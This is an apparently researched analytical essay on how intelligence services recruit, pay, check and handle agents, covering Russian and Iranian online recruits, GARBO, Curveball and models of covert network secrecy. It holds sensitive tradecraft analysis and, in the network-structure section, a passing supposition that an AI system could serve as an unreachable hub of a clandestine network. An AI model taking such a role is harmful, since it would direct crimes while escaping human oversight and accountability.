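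Moti Maman, whose arrest was made public in September 2024, was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2025. He was not a typical online recruit, since he was in his seventies and had twice gone to Iran to meet intelligence officers. In October 2026 the Israeli news site Mako reported that some other recruits had also received long sentences, but that the great majority of cases had not reached a verdict. Most public information about these recruits therefore comes from prosecutors' allegations.

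The tasks can be very small. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a 14-year-old with writing graffiti and filming streets, the Tel Aviv skyline and the area around a hospital, for payment in cryptocurrency. He thought his clients were connected with Iran.

Another case shows how easily a recruit can cheat a handler he has never met. Somebody in a Telegram group asked a young man from central Israel whether he would do "illegal" work for money. According to the indictment, he falsely claimed to have served in military intelligence and had a friend use AI to produce two documents with Israeli flags, supposedly secret plans for an Israeli and American attack on Iran. The handler had sent him more than 75,000 shekels (over $20,000), some of it allegedly stolen from an Israeli company's hacked bank account, so the handler may not have been spending much of Iran's own money. i24NEWS's *Israel arrests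 two citizens over alleged Iran espionage recruitment plot* adds that the young man stayed in contact even after his relatives received threats from the Iranian side.

Other recruits had access to military sites or information. In May 2026 prosecutors in Haifa charged three soldiers and a civilian over tasks they had allegedly carried out for Iran as minors, before they joined the army. One of them had recruited the rest. NEWSru Israel reports that they filmed railway stations, shopping malls and an air force technical school that some of them attended. Military prosecutors had already charged two air force technicians with working for Iran, and one was accused of passing on training material about fighter aircraft. The technicians said contact had ended when they refused tasks involving weapons, but they later tried to revive it because they wanted the money.

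These cases lend some support to Riehle's warning. Israel drafts most of its young people, so a 17-year-old who films a shopping mall today may have access to an air base two years later. A service that pays enough teenagers for trivial work will end up with a few insiders without having to search for them. It is less clear whether such a recruit would then spy for years. The technicians appear to have cared about little besides the payments, so their handlers would have had to keep paying them and could have lost them to anyone who offered more.

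### What the money buys

Participants in RUSI's workshop reported offers of a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and as much as $10,000 for a murder. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the paper, describes "almost a pricing menu" in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in Western Europe. These figures come from unnamed police officers, researchers and journalists, so they indicate the range of offers better than the average.

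What recruits actually receive can be very different. The first two cases in the table come from RUSI and the other three from the Leyton sentencing remarks.

| Person and task | Promised | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, reconnaissance in Poland, 2024 | Not known | About $600 in Bitcoin |
| An 18-year-old, arson at an IKEA store in Vilnius, 2024 | €10,000 | A used vehicle |
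| Dylan Earl, organizing the Leyton arson | Not known | €5,000 in cryptocurrency, by his own account |
| Jake Reeves, arranging the Leyton arson | £8,000 | Apparently nothing |
| Nii Mensah, carrying out the Leyton arson | £20,000 | No evidence of any payment |

If Earl told the truth, the damage from the Leyton fire cost roughly 300 times what his principals paid. Cheating the recruits helped keep the payment low, but it could also give them a reason to feign commitment. Reeves said he had kept discussing the Mayfair attacks only to string Earl along until he got paid, and Evans told police he had been after a refund for bad cocaine. Neither man had much reason to be honest about this, but a principal who underpays people and never meets them cannot know which of them mean what they say.

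Many of these jobs fail. In September 2024 a GRU network tried twice to burn the premises of a Lithuanian company that makes military equipment for Ukraine. The second pair of arsonists, brought from Spain, failed to set the equipment alight. The network also sent a Cuban to assess the damage, according to ICCT. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in 2024 that Russia was using criminals because it could not use its own people, and that these criminals were unreliable and usually easy to catch.

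Some of these agents are hard to catch and do harm. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo companies and aviation authorities had to tighten security. In November 2025, men working for Russian intelligence blew up a railway track in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. The men had come from Belarus and went straight back. One had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time, and it used him again despite his part in a failed bombing in Ukraine.

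Nobody outside the Russian services can calculate a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many people the services contacted or how many jobs failed unnoticed. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defense research institute, described the method to OCCRP as "trash fishing". He said it rarely catches anything but costs very little.

Many officials and researchers argue that Russia benefits even when an attack fails. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service told OCCRP that it is enough if people panic and begin to doubt that the state works. In The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Redlowska says that failed attacks create fear, use up security resources and show how governments respond. Arrests can also benefit Russia. Many of those detained in Poland have been Ukrainians, and the RUSI participants believe that Russia hires them partly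 to turn Poles against refugees.

This argument has some merit, but it is hard to test. If a burned warehouse, a petrol bomb that goes out and an arrest all count as successes, no result could show that the campaign is failing. Better evidence would be a fall in support for Ukraine after attacks became public, or security spending far above what Russia paid. RUSI offers no measurements of public opinion, but it does have examples of such spending. Poland, for instance, sent thousands of soldiers to guard its infrastructure after the railway explosion.

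Poland also responded to that attack by closing the last Russian consulate on its territory, which left Moscow with fewer places to post intelligence officers and even more reason to hire strangers.

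## Handling an agent: instructions, payment, checking and control

A recruiter who hires a stranger to burn a warehouse can ask for a video of the fire, but a handler who wants secrets usually gets a report. He can't tell from the report alone whether the agent copied the information from a file, heard it from a friend or made it up.

### What a handler does

Handling starts with instructions. Headquarters sends questions, and the handler decides which ones the agent can safely pursue. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) describes a constant tension over this, because headquarters often wants answers that would take the agent beyond his normal access.

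The questions a handler asks an agent also reveal something about the handler's plans. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes what Britain learned from the questions Germany sent to agents whom the British secretly controlled. A country planning to land in the southwest would not keep asking about defences in the southeast. When Germany stopped asking about beach defences altogether, it was a clear sign that it had given up on invading.

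The handler also pays the agent. In the Second World War, Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, sold documents to Germany under the code name Cicero. His handler deliberately counted the money slowly in front of him, and later wrote that this gave him a certain power over Bazna. The notes were counterfeit, and by Petkus's account the postwar German government refused to compensate Bazna. Spies cannot sue, so they rely on a service's reputation for keeping its word. After the Soviet authorities caught Oleg Penkovsky, a 1963 memorandum urged the CIA to show concern for him, mainly because future recruits might otherwise think it abandoned its agents.

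Handlers spend much of their time on the agent's state of mind. Masterman thought every double agent was prone to be "vain, moody, and introspective", and that idleness made this worse, so he recommended finding each one an ordinary job. A man who had changed sides to save his life might despise himself months later and decide he would rather die than carry on.

A case may end because the agent loses access, wants to stop or turns out to be lying. The service then has to keep its promises to him and consider his safety. Masterman advised against ending a doubtful case irreversibly, because such cases often revived unexpectedly.

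### Hidden action and hidden type

Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. They use "agent" for anyone who works on someone else's behalf, such as an employee or a lawyer. The problem arises when the two sides' interests conflict and one side has information the other lacks.

Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe, or cannot prove, what the agent does. An agent may say he searched the files when he stayed at his desk. Hidden type means that the principal does not know what kind of person the agent is. He may be an honest source, a fabricator or a double agent. Better supervision helps with hidden action, but it may not expose a double agent, who may carry out every instruction perfectly.

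When employers can't tell which applicants are suitable, they sometimes offer terms that put off the unsuitable ones. *Agency Theory* gives the example of an apprenticeship that pays below the market rate and leads to a raise, which deters people who don't intend to stay. Starting an agent on low pay might deter a casual fraudster in the same way, but it would do little against a double agent, because the service they really work for can make up the difference.

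An agent has reason to continue as long as:

**pay + other rewards > value of his alternatives + (probability of capture × cost of capture)**

Suppose the benefits and costs of spying for Daniel, the gas company economist, can be measured in dollars per month. His handler pays him $2,000, and he values her help with his daughter's education at $1,000. If he stopped spying, he could earn $500 from private tutoring. He thinks there is a 0.5% chance each month that the police will catch him, and he would pay $400,000 to avoid being caught, so the risk costs him $2,000. Spying brings him $3,000 and costs him $2,500, so he continues.

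Then the police arrest a colleague, and Daniel decides that his own risk has doubled to 1%. Spying now costs him $4,500 a month. His handler must offer him more than $1,500 in extra rewards or persuade him that the arrest had nothing to do with him. Reassuring him is cheaper, so she has a reason to do it even when the arrest did involve him.

The condition depends on what the agent believes. The Russian pensioners who thought they were helping the FSB saw little risk of arrest, so they needed hardly any pay. Blackmail instead makes the alternative to cooperating worse.

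### Salary or payment by results

Meeting this condition keeps Daniel in the arrangement but doesn't make him work. Suppose searching the files properly costs him another $400 a month in effort and risk, and turns up something new half the time. The table shows how much better off he would be than if he quit. Each scheme pays an honest searcher $2,000 a month on average.

| Payment | Does nothing | Searches honestly | Invents a report, and nobody checks |
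|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 salary | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| $4,000 for each new report | −$1,500 | $100 | $2,500 |
| $1,500 salary plus $1,000 for each new report | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |

If Daniel receives a salary, he does best by doing nothing and telling his handler every month that there was nothing new. Paying him only for reports makes doing nothing unattractive, but it makes inventing reports far more profitable than gathering real information.

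The result depends on how well she checks. Suppose the service holds $6,000 of back pay that Daniel loses if she catches him inventing something. If he searches and finds nothing, he gains on average by inventing a report worth $4,000 to him, unless she would catch at least 40% of such inventions. If the report would earn him only a $1,000 bonus, catching about 14% is enough to deter him. A salary with a modest bonus therefore needs much less checking than payment by results, but Daniel has to believe that the back pay exists. Robert Hanssen, for example, did not believe Moscow when it said it was keeping $800,000 for him.

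Ho (2007), in *An Economic Analysis of Military Intelligence*, calculates that a spy will search for evidence of an enemy weapon only if the bonus is at least the cost of the search divided by the probability that the weapon exists. For Daniel, using the probability that a search succeeds instead, the minimum bonus is $400 ÷ 0.5, or $800.

Ho also considers a spy who finds the evidence and offers to sell his silence to the enemy. To prevent this, his employer must pay at least as much as that silence is worth to the enemy, which may be more than the information is worth to the employer. Ho suggests appealing to the spy's patriotism, relying on his hope of future work, or hiring two spies and paying more to one who reports the weapon when the other does not.

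Her model assumes that a spy cannot fabricate evidence of a weapon that doesn't exist, so it leaves out the main danger of paying by results. If spies can fabricate evidence, the bonus that gets an honest spy to work also rewards a dishonest one for inventing a weapon.

### The Double-Cross system

During the Second World War, MI5 controlled most of the agents whom Germany thought it had in Britain. Some were captured spies who worked for the British to save their lives, while others had volunteered. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee met weekly to decide what the agents could tell Germany. It was named after the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross. Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired it, wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

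He was describing his own side's success, but he wrote in 1945 for a small official readership, and he admitted that the British had been extraordinarily lucky. After the fall of France, few travelers could reach Britain, so Germany had trouble sending anyone to check on its agents. The British were also reading German secret messages, so they could see whether Berlin believed a report.

MI5 dealt with hidden action by watching its agents closely. A cooperative parachutist might need a full-time case officer, a radio operator, at least two guards and a housekeeper. The case officer was supposed to know the agent's life well enough to tell when he ought to be complaining about money. If Germany asked about factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the agent there so that he would report what a real spy could have seen.

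Masterman recommended that MI5 agree on generous pay with its agents early, and give volunteers a percentage of whatever Germany sent, because an agent who saw large sums arrive and received little of them would become resentful. Germany sent about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, nearly enough to cover the cost of the whole system. MI5 used the size of Germany's payments as a rough measure of how much Germany trusted each agent.

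### GARBO's invented network

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, offered three times in 1941 to spy for Britain, and the British turned him away each time. He then went to the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, and posed as a pro-Nazi official about to travel to London. The Abwehr gave him a short course in spying and told him to build a network in Britain.

Pujol went to Lisbon instead. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes him writing reports from "London" using a guidebook, some reference works and magazines from a library. He had never been to Britain, and told his handlers that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, a mistake they did not notice. He also began inventing sub-agents he claimed to have recruited.

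In April 1942 the British finally brought Pujol to London and gave him the code name GARBO. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, expanded the network to 27 invented people, although MI5 elsewhere gives the figure as 28. They included a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of Fascists in Swansea. Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each.

The Abwehr therefore had two layers of hidden action. It couldn't watch Pujol, and it relied on him for everything it knew about the sub-agents it was paying for, all of whom were fictitious.

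GARBO's handlers were much stricter with him early on than later. In September 1941 they told him to leave out his opinions and third-hand information. By May 1944 they were letting him decide which of their questions his sub-agents should pursue. When he complained about money or threatened to quit, they usually tried to keep him happy. When a German radio operator missed an urgent transmission that GARBO had arranged for the early hours of D-Day, June 6, 1944, he told his handlers that he could accept no excuses and that only his ideals kept him working.

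Three days after the Normandy landings began, the double agent GARBO reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. According to MI5, Germany kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions there throughout July and August. GARBO's report was not the only reason, since other double agents supported the story and Hitler had long thought the Pas de Calais the most likely landing place. In late July, GARBO's German handlers told him that he had won the Iron Cross.

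### Why the German checks failed

The Abwehr checked its agents by asking for precise facts, such as the locations of army divisions, which it could compare with aerial photographs, newspapers and other agents' reports. It sometimes recorded an agent's style of tapping Morse code during training, so that a British operator would have trouble replacing him. It also met some agents in neutral countries. One agent received questions about dividing his dead grandmother's estate. The questions may or may not have been a test, but Masterman thought the case would have collapsed if the man had not been sincerely helping the British.

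German intelligence gained little from comparing its agents' reports when MI5 had written most of them. The Twenty Committee removed glaring contradictions and made sure the reports were not suspiciously alike. Intercepted Allied messages could have provided independent evidence, but the CIA's *The German Intelligence Service and the War*, a 1945 report, says that Germany never centralized its codebreaking and that the intelligence service did not control it.

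Pujol had already deceived the Abwehr from Lisbon, alone and without access to its secret messages, so British skill does not fully explain why the Germans believed him. His German handlers could have checked his reports by asking someone who knew Glasgow what people drank there. *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, on the personal research blog Coldspur, asks why GARBO's heavy radio traffic did not make the Germans suspicious. He was sending about four transmissions a day before D-Day, and the British should have been able to find a real spy who did that.

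Abwehr handlers had reasons not to scrutinize their agents too closely. An officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on their reputation. When Berlin doubted an agent, his handler usually defended him. Masterman found that the Germans rarely recruited people whom the British deliberately put in their way, but clung to mediocre agents they had discovered themselves. The principal-agent problem between handler and agent also existed between headquarters and handler, because headquarters could not see how honestly the handler was judging his source.

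MI5 once deliberately made crude mistakes in handling an agent so that Germany would realize he was under British control and trust the other agents more. But the Germans went on believing him. A false report did not necessarily expose an agent either. When several agents warned of an invasion of Norway that never came, Germany could conclude that the Allies had changed their plans or that British dummy equipment had fooled an honest observer.

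*Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent coerced by two rival services. He survives only while the beliefs of both services stay within certain limits, and the relationship eventually collapses, partly because one service gradually learns what he is. The model does not fit Pujol exactly, because he was a volunteer. The Abwehr also learned remarkably little about what he was. After a scare in September 1944, Pujol went into hiding, but reports from his imaginary network continued.

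All this was easier because the Germans were too far away to see the places and people in the reports. Self-interest and habit also kept them from making full use of the evidence they already had.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans called Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The BND sent summaries of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 reports based on them.

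In 2005, the American presidential commission on Iraq's weapons intelligence reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had not tried to establish whether the Iraqi informant known as Curveball was telling the truth. The DIA had seen its role as passing on German material. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, and only one American official is known to have met him, briefly, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, could question him repeatedly in Germany, but most of the evidence was in Iraq.

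Some of that evidence contradicted him. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the way. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it there to deceive them. Another source seemed to support his story. That source's report stayed in circulation even though the DIA had already labeled the source a fabricator.

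In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims in his speech to the UN Security Council. A senior CIA officer later said that a German official had warned him the source might be inventing things, but the agency's leaders denied that the warning had reached them. The CIA finally questioned al-Janabi in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and two months later the agency withdrew his reports.

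In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring Saddam Hussein down, which contradicts an early press theory, repeated by Ho, that Saddam had planted false defectors. Al-Janabi may have preferred to give that motive rather than a less flattering one, since an asylum seeker with valuable secrets could also expect better treatment than one without. He could see that interesting answers helped him even without a fee for each report.

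Curveball apparently acted alone, without the kind of support MI5 gave GARBO. His claims still reached a much larger audience than those of most double agents, because each organization that passed them on knew less about him than the one before.

### The Cuban doubles

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and told the CIA that nearly all the agents it thought it had in Cuba worked for the Cuban government. Brian Latell, a former CIA Cuba analyst, puts the number of these double agents at about four dozen in *Castro's Secrets* (2012). That summer, Cuban state television presented some of them as heroes and broadcast secretly filmed footage of American officers at work.

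According to Latell, the CIA badly underestimated Cuban intelligence. Some of the double agents had reportedly passed polygraph tests, in which an examiner records breathing, pulse and sweating while asking questions. Doubles in a large network can also corroborate one another, because each one makes the others' reports look normal. The CIA learned the truth from a defector, which suggests that its routine checks were not working.

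### How services check a source

Services usually start by cross-checking an agent's reports against other information, as the CIA did with Tolkachev's. They do not publish error rates for this, but the main source of error is treating reports as independent when they are not. In the Second World War, Germany received reports from many apparent sources in Britain, but MI5 was writing them all. Cross-checking is also weakest when an agent reports something nobody else knows, and services value agents most for such reports.

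A handler can set a test task, such as finding out a fact the service already knows. This catches a lazy fabricator, but it is much less useful against a double agent, whose real masters can supply the right answer. Suppose 90% of honest agents and 80% of double agents pass a test. A service that was 80% sure its agent was honest should be only about 82% sure after he passes.

A handler would learn more from a test that a double agent could pass only by seriously harming the side he really works for. Masterman said that the British would not send Germany anything worth more than what they might later gain from the deception. The KGB had good reason to trust Robert Hanssen when he named Soviet officers who were spying for the United States, because the Americans were very unlikely to sacrifice real sources to build up a false one.

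Of the methods for checking an agent, the polygraph has the best-studied errors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that tests about a specific incident do better than chance but are far from perfect. It also calculated how a fairly accurate test would perform on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean missing eight of the spies.

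Those figures describe employees, among whom spies are rare. Doubles may be common among recruited agents, so a failed test is stronger evidence of deception, but a pass can still mislead. If 20 of 40 agents were doubles, about 21 people would pass at the more sensitive setting, and four of them would be doubles. A test that accurate should also have caught most of the CIA's four dozen Cubans. Either many of them were never tested, or the polygraph did much worse on people whom an intelligence service had prepared.

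## How clandestine networks are divided up, and what secrecy costs

The Abwehr could learn about GARBO's sub-agents only from GARBO, which is how he got away with inventing them. Real networks often compartmentalize in this way on purpose, but this also makes it harder for the people in charge to know what is happening below them.

### What one arrest gives away

Suppose a coordinator runs nine operatives. If all ten people know one another, any one of them can give the police the other nine names. In a hub-and-spoke network, the coordinator deals with each operative separately, so an arrested operative can name only the coordinator, but the coordinator can still name all nine operatives.

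The coordinator could instead divide the nine into three cells, small groups whose members know each other but nobody in the other cells. One person in each cell, its leader, also knows the coordinator. An ordinary member can then betray two people, a leader can betray three, and the coordinator can betray the three leaders. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) describes networks that plant roadside bombs as loosely connected cells with separate jobs, such as finance, planning and logistics. An arrest in the finance cell may cut off the network's money without exposing the people who make the bombs.

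A cut-out between a cell leader and the coordinator gives the coordinator time to hear about an arrest and disappear. But messages take longer, and the coordinator has to trust the cut-out's account of what the cell is doing. If the cut-out is arrested or falls ill, the coordinator may have no way to find the cell.

All this covers only what people remember, and a phone like Dylan Earl's can hold far more. Cells that are separate in principle can also share a car, a bank account or a radio.

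### The Red Orchestra

German counterintelligence used the name "Red Orchestra" (*Rote Kapelle*) for a collection of Soviet spy networks and anti-Nazi groups during the Second World War. Soviet intelligence officers called radio transmitters "music boxes" and their operators "musicians", according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979) uses the name for Soviet networks in Western Europe between 1936 and 1945. The Germans also used it for circles of friends in Berlin who printed leaflets, helped Jews escape and passed military information to the Allies. These groups had no single leader and often worked independently, so an arrest in Brussels should have done little harm in Berlin.

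Leopold Trepper, a Soviet military intelligence officer, built a network in Belgium and later in France. Konstantin Jeffremov, another Soviet officer, had his own group in the Netherlands and later in Belgium. Both needed radios to reach Moscow, and German direction-finding teams could trace a radio while it was transmitting. In December 1941 one of these teams raided a house in Brussels and caught Rita Arnould, a housekeeper and courier. The Germans also captured Mikhail Makarov, a Soviet officer.

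The operators had been using a book as the key to their cipher, and Arnould remembered some of the titles she had seen in the house. In the summer of 1942, German codebreakers used one of these books to read old messages. In one message, Moscow had sent its officer in Brussels the addresses of contacts in Berlin because it was having trouble reaching them by radio. The Gestapo arrested Harro Schulze-Boysen, a central figure in the Berlin groups, at the end of August, and more than a hundred other people after him. Arnould didn't need to know any of them for her information to lead to their arrests, because Moscow had sent the Berlin addresses to Brussels by radio.

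The raid also left the Soviet groups in Belgium more dependent on Johann Wenzel, a German communist and highly skilled radio operator. The Germans traced him too, in the summer of 1942. In the house they found two messages, not yet enciphered, with details of Germany's plans for its offensive in the southern Soviet Union. An operator who sends messages for several sources endangers all of them when he is caught, even if the sources have never met.

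Forgers and couriers created similar connections. Abraham Rajchmann supplied identity papers, while his assistant Malvina Gruber worked as a cut-out and took people across borders. Jeffremov went through Rajchmann to get new papers from a Belgian policeman, but the policeman was working for the Germans, who arrested Jeffremov. Giving each cell its own forger and radio operator would have been safer, but people with those skills were scarce, and recruiting more would have brought its own risks.

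The Germans then made captured operators keep transmitting so that Moscow would think they were still free. According to a CIA file, a German veteran of the special unit that hunted the networks assumed he had almost complete control of the Soviet networks in France and the Low Countries. But British investigators thought that Trepper and a fellow officer known as Kent had warned Moscow through French Communist channels that the Germans knew nothing about. If the British were right, the two men could do this because they had a second line of communication, which strict separation would have denied them.

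### A model of the trade-off

Mathematicians have tried to work out which arrangement best balances secrecy against the need to communicate. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, score each possible network on both and multiply the scores. In their simplest case, investigators are equally likely to detect any member, and a detected member exposes everyone he communicates with directly. Secrecy is the share of the network that stays hidden on average. For *n* people and *m* links between them:

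**secrecy = (n² − n − 2m) / n²**

The formula subtracts *n* because the detected person is always lost, and 2*m* because either person on a link can expose the other. The distance between two people is the smallest number of links a message must travel to get from one to the other. Communication then depends on all the distances added together, counting each pair once in each direction:

**communication = n(n − 1) / sum of distances**

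A network scores 1 for communication if everyone can talk directly to everyone else, and the score falls as messages have to go through more people.

In a star of five people, one is in the middle and the other four communicate only with him. If investigators detect one of the four, that person and the hub are exposed, and three people stay hidden. If they detect the hub, all five are exposed. On average 2.4 of the five stay hidden, so secrecy is 0.48. The distances add up to 32, so communication is 20/32, or 0.625. The product of secrecy and communication is 0.30. The table compares this with three other arrangements of five people.

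| Arrangement | Links | Secrecy | Communication | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Line | 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Everyone linked | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The star scores higher here only because a detected member always gives away his contacts. If each contact had just a 10% chance of exposure, linking everyone would score 0.72 and the star 0.48. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2013) finds that the star is better only when that chance is above one half. A group that trusts its encrypted chat will therefore be tempted to put everybody in it. If the police then unlock one phone, they can expose everyone in the chat, which is the case in the bottom row of the table.

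The weakest part of this case is the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be detected. The hub is easier to find because he sends more messages and meets more people, and he is of more interest to the police because he probably knows the plans and holds the money. Lindelauf and colleagues also consider a version in which well-connected members are more likely to be detected. For the five people above, this lowers the star's score to 0.23, while the ring's stays at 0.27. For larger networks, they find that rings with extra links, or wheels, are best.

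The police can also use the first set of names to find more. In a star of 50 people, an arrested outer member leads to the hub, and the hub leads to everyone else. In a ring of 50, two steps expose only five people, but a message travels almost 13 links on average. The star becomes much more attractive if investigators can't reach the hub, because it is a person in Moscow or perhaps an AI system. In *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006), an economic model of criminal organizations, sharing information helps members cooperate but makes them more vulnerable to the police. Nasution and Elfida summarize one consequence, which is that the person at the top of a hierarchy should be the one the authorities are least likely to find.

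### What real networks look like

The evidence that clandestine groups choose their structure this way is mixed. The sociologist Nick Crossley writes that early researchers expected the need for secrecy to push networks into particular shapes, but later studies found a good deal of variation. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes research on the cells behind several attacks in Southeast Asia and the Madrid attack. The cells became more tightly connected as the attacks approached, and their members did not seem to reorganize much for secrecy, perhaps because they felt safe or had too much to do.

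In 2007, the criminologist Carlo Morselli and two colleagues offered an explanation for some of the variation. Drug traffickers need regular deals to make money, so they tend to favor efficiency, while terrorists preparing a single attack can wait longer and put more emphasis on security. But the attack cells that grew denser suggest that terrorists lose patience near the end.

Police in Montreal seized 11 shipments from a drug ring over two years but arrested nobody until the final phase, which gave researchers an unusual chance to watch a network change under pressure. *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) reconstructs the ring from intercepted communications. As the seizures continued, the ring became less centralized and different people became its key members. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, which criminologists usually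 treat as a strength, may have made the eventual collapse worse. Traffickers who work around a lost shipment have to call new people, and the Montreal police were intercepting those calls.

This was one drug ring under exceptionally close surveillance, so it can't show how most networks respond. Other maps of secret networks can be biased by how investigators put them together, and *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to this. A man may look like the hub only because the police tapped his phone and not his partner's.

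### Why leaders keep risky records

Records are dangerous to a secret group, but many leaders insist on them. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines why in *The terrorist's dilemma*, using case studies and terrorist groups' internal documents. Leaders want to know how their people spend money and whether they attack the right targets. To find out, they need reports, receipts and messages, which the police can capture. A case officer who can't see what an agent does has a similar problem, but in a terrorist group the records that help solve it can also send members to prison.

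*The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes how Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, contacted operatives in Yemen in the 1990s to reprimand them for buying a new fax machine. Sending the message put a secretive organization at risk over a minor purchase, but if members learn that nobody checks what they spend, some will start spending the money on themselves.

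According to Boing Boing's (2013) summary of Shapiro, the alternative is a chaotic series of overlapping and self-defeating attacks. On this account, leaders are right to accept some risk of exposure, even though capturing one leader with good records may bring down the whole group. Wagner's closer supervision of Dylan Earl after the Leyton fire likewise created more messages that someone could find. The direct links that Schuurman found between Russian officers and low-level agents may also have come from a wish for closer supervision, though carelessness would explain them too.

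The documents behind this argument are biased toward groups that write things down, because researchers can study those records, especially once soldiers or police have captured them, while groups that keep everything in their heads leave very little evidence. Shapiro's material is therefore much better for explaining why some leaders keep records than for estimating how many do. A leader also has less need for records if he doesn't care which warehouse burns and pays only after seeing a video.

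### How long a group can keep a secret

Even a well-divided group has to worry that somebody will talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate this risk in order to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows the secret has a small, fixed chance *p* of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know, the probability of a fatal leak within *t* years is:

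**L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))**

The inner part, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people gives the secret away in a year. The rest of the formula turns this into a risk over *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated), and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, this gave about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee figure was almost the same. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave about 245 in a million, roughly 60 times the PRISM figure.

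The table shows what the formula gives for groups of different sizes trying to keep a secret for five years.

| People who know | Leak within five years, lowest *p* | Leak within five years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

As long as the risk is small, doubling either the number of people or the time roughly doubles it. The choice of *p* matters more than either, and it depends on three cases.

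Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. Grimes had originally said that if a secret concerned a single event, the risk of exposure would eventually fall as the people who knew it died. This was wrong because their deaths cannot undo a leak that has already happened. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, so the total can only rise, though it rises more slowly as people die. For a one-off event involving about 1,328 people with an average age of 40, the chance of exposure passes 5% within ten years. The formula for groups of constant size did not change, so the table needs no change.

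Grimes acknowledges that relying on exposed secrets may make *p* too high, because it leaves out secrets that were kept. He argues that his other choices lower it. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff, although far fewer of them would have known about the program. If only 3,000 had known, his method would give a *p* ten times higher. Nobody can tell which error is larger without knowing about the secrets that haven't been exposed.

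Applying these rates to strangers hired online would be worse than guessing from too little data, because their situation is so different. The people in Grimes's cases had government careers to lose. A man who burns a warehouse for a few hundred euros may have less reason to stay quiet, particularly if nobody pays him, but he may also have nothing important to tell. Grimes says that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count toward *N*, and by that standard the truck drivers who carried hidden Ukrainian drones would not have counted.

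The model also leaves out detection by outsiders, which is how the police caught the Leyton group, and it cannot describe such rapid exposure. The police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire. Because Grimes treats a yearly probability as a rate, his formula can never give a 50% chance of exposure in less than about eight months, however many people are involved and however careless they are.

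## How recruited agents and their networks are discovered

Investigators who hunt spies may start with a tip, a visit to an embassy or a run of unexplained losses.

### What first gives a spy away

In the PERSEREC database of Americans who spied, surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known detection methods in every period since 1947. Confessions, telephone taps and offers to sell secrets account for smaller shares. A few spies were discovered almost by accident, for instance through documents captured in the Iraq War. Herbig warns that much of this information is missing because investigators protect their methods, and that what they release may be vague or even doctored.

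"Surveillance" also reveals little about what first gave a spy away, since investigators rarely follow someone without a reason. Embassies and military missions are an exception, because the FBI can watch the building and see who comes. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret congressional testimony. In 1985 he took home a pile of classified pages, telephoned the Soviet Military Office and said he was on his way. The FBI saw him arrive. Agents posing as Soviets then called him and suggested meeting in a hotel. He told them he had already handed over more than 40 pages and wanted $5,000.

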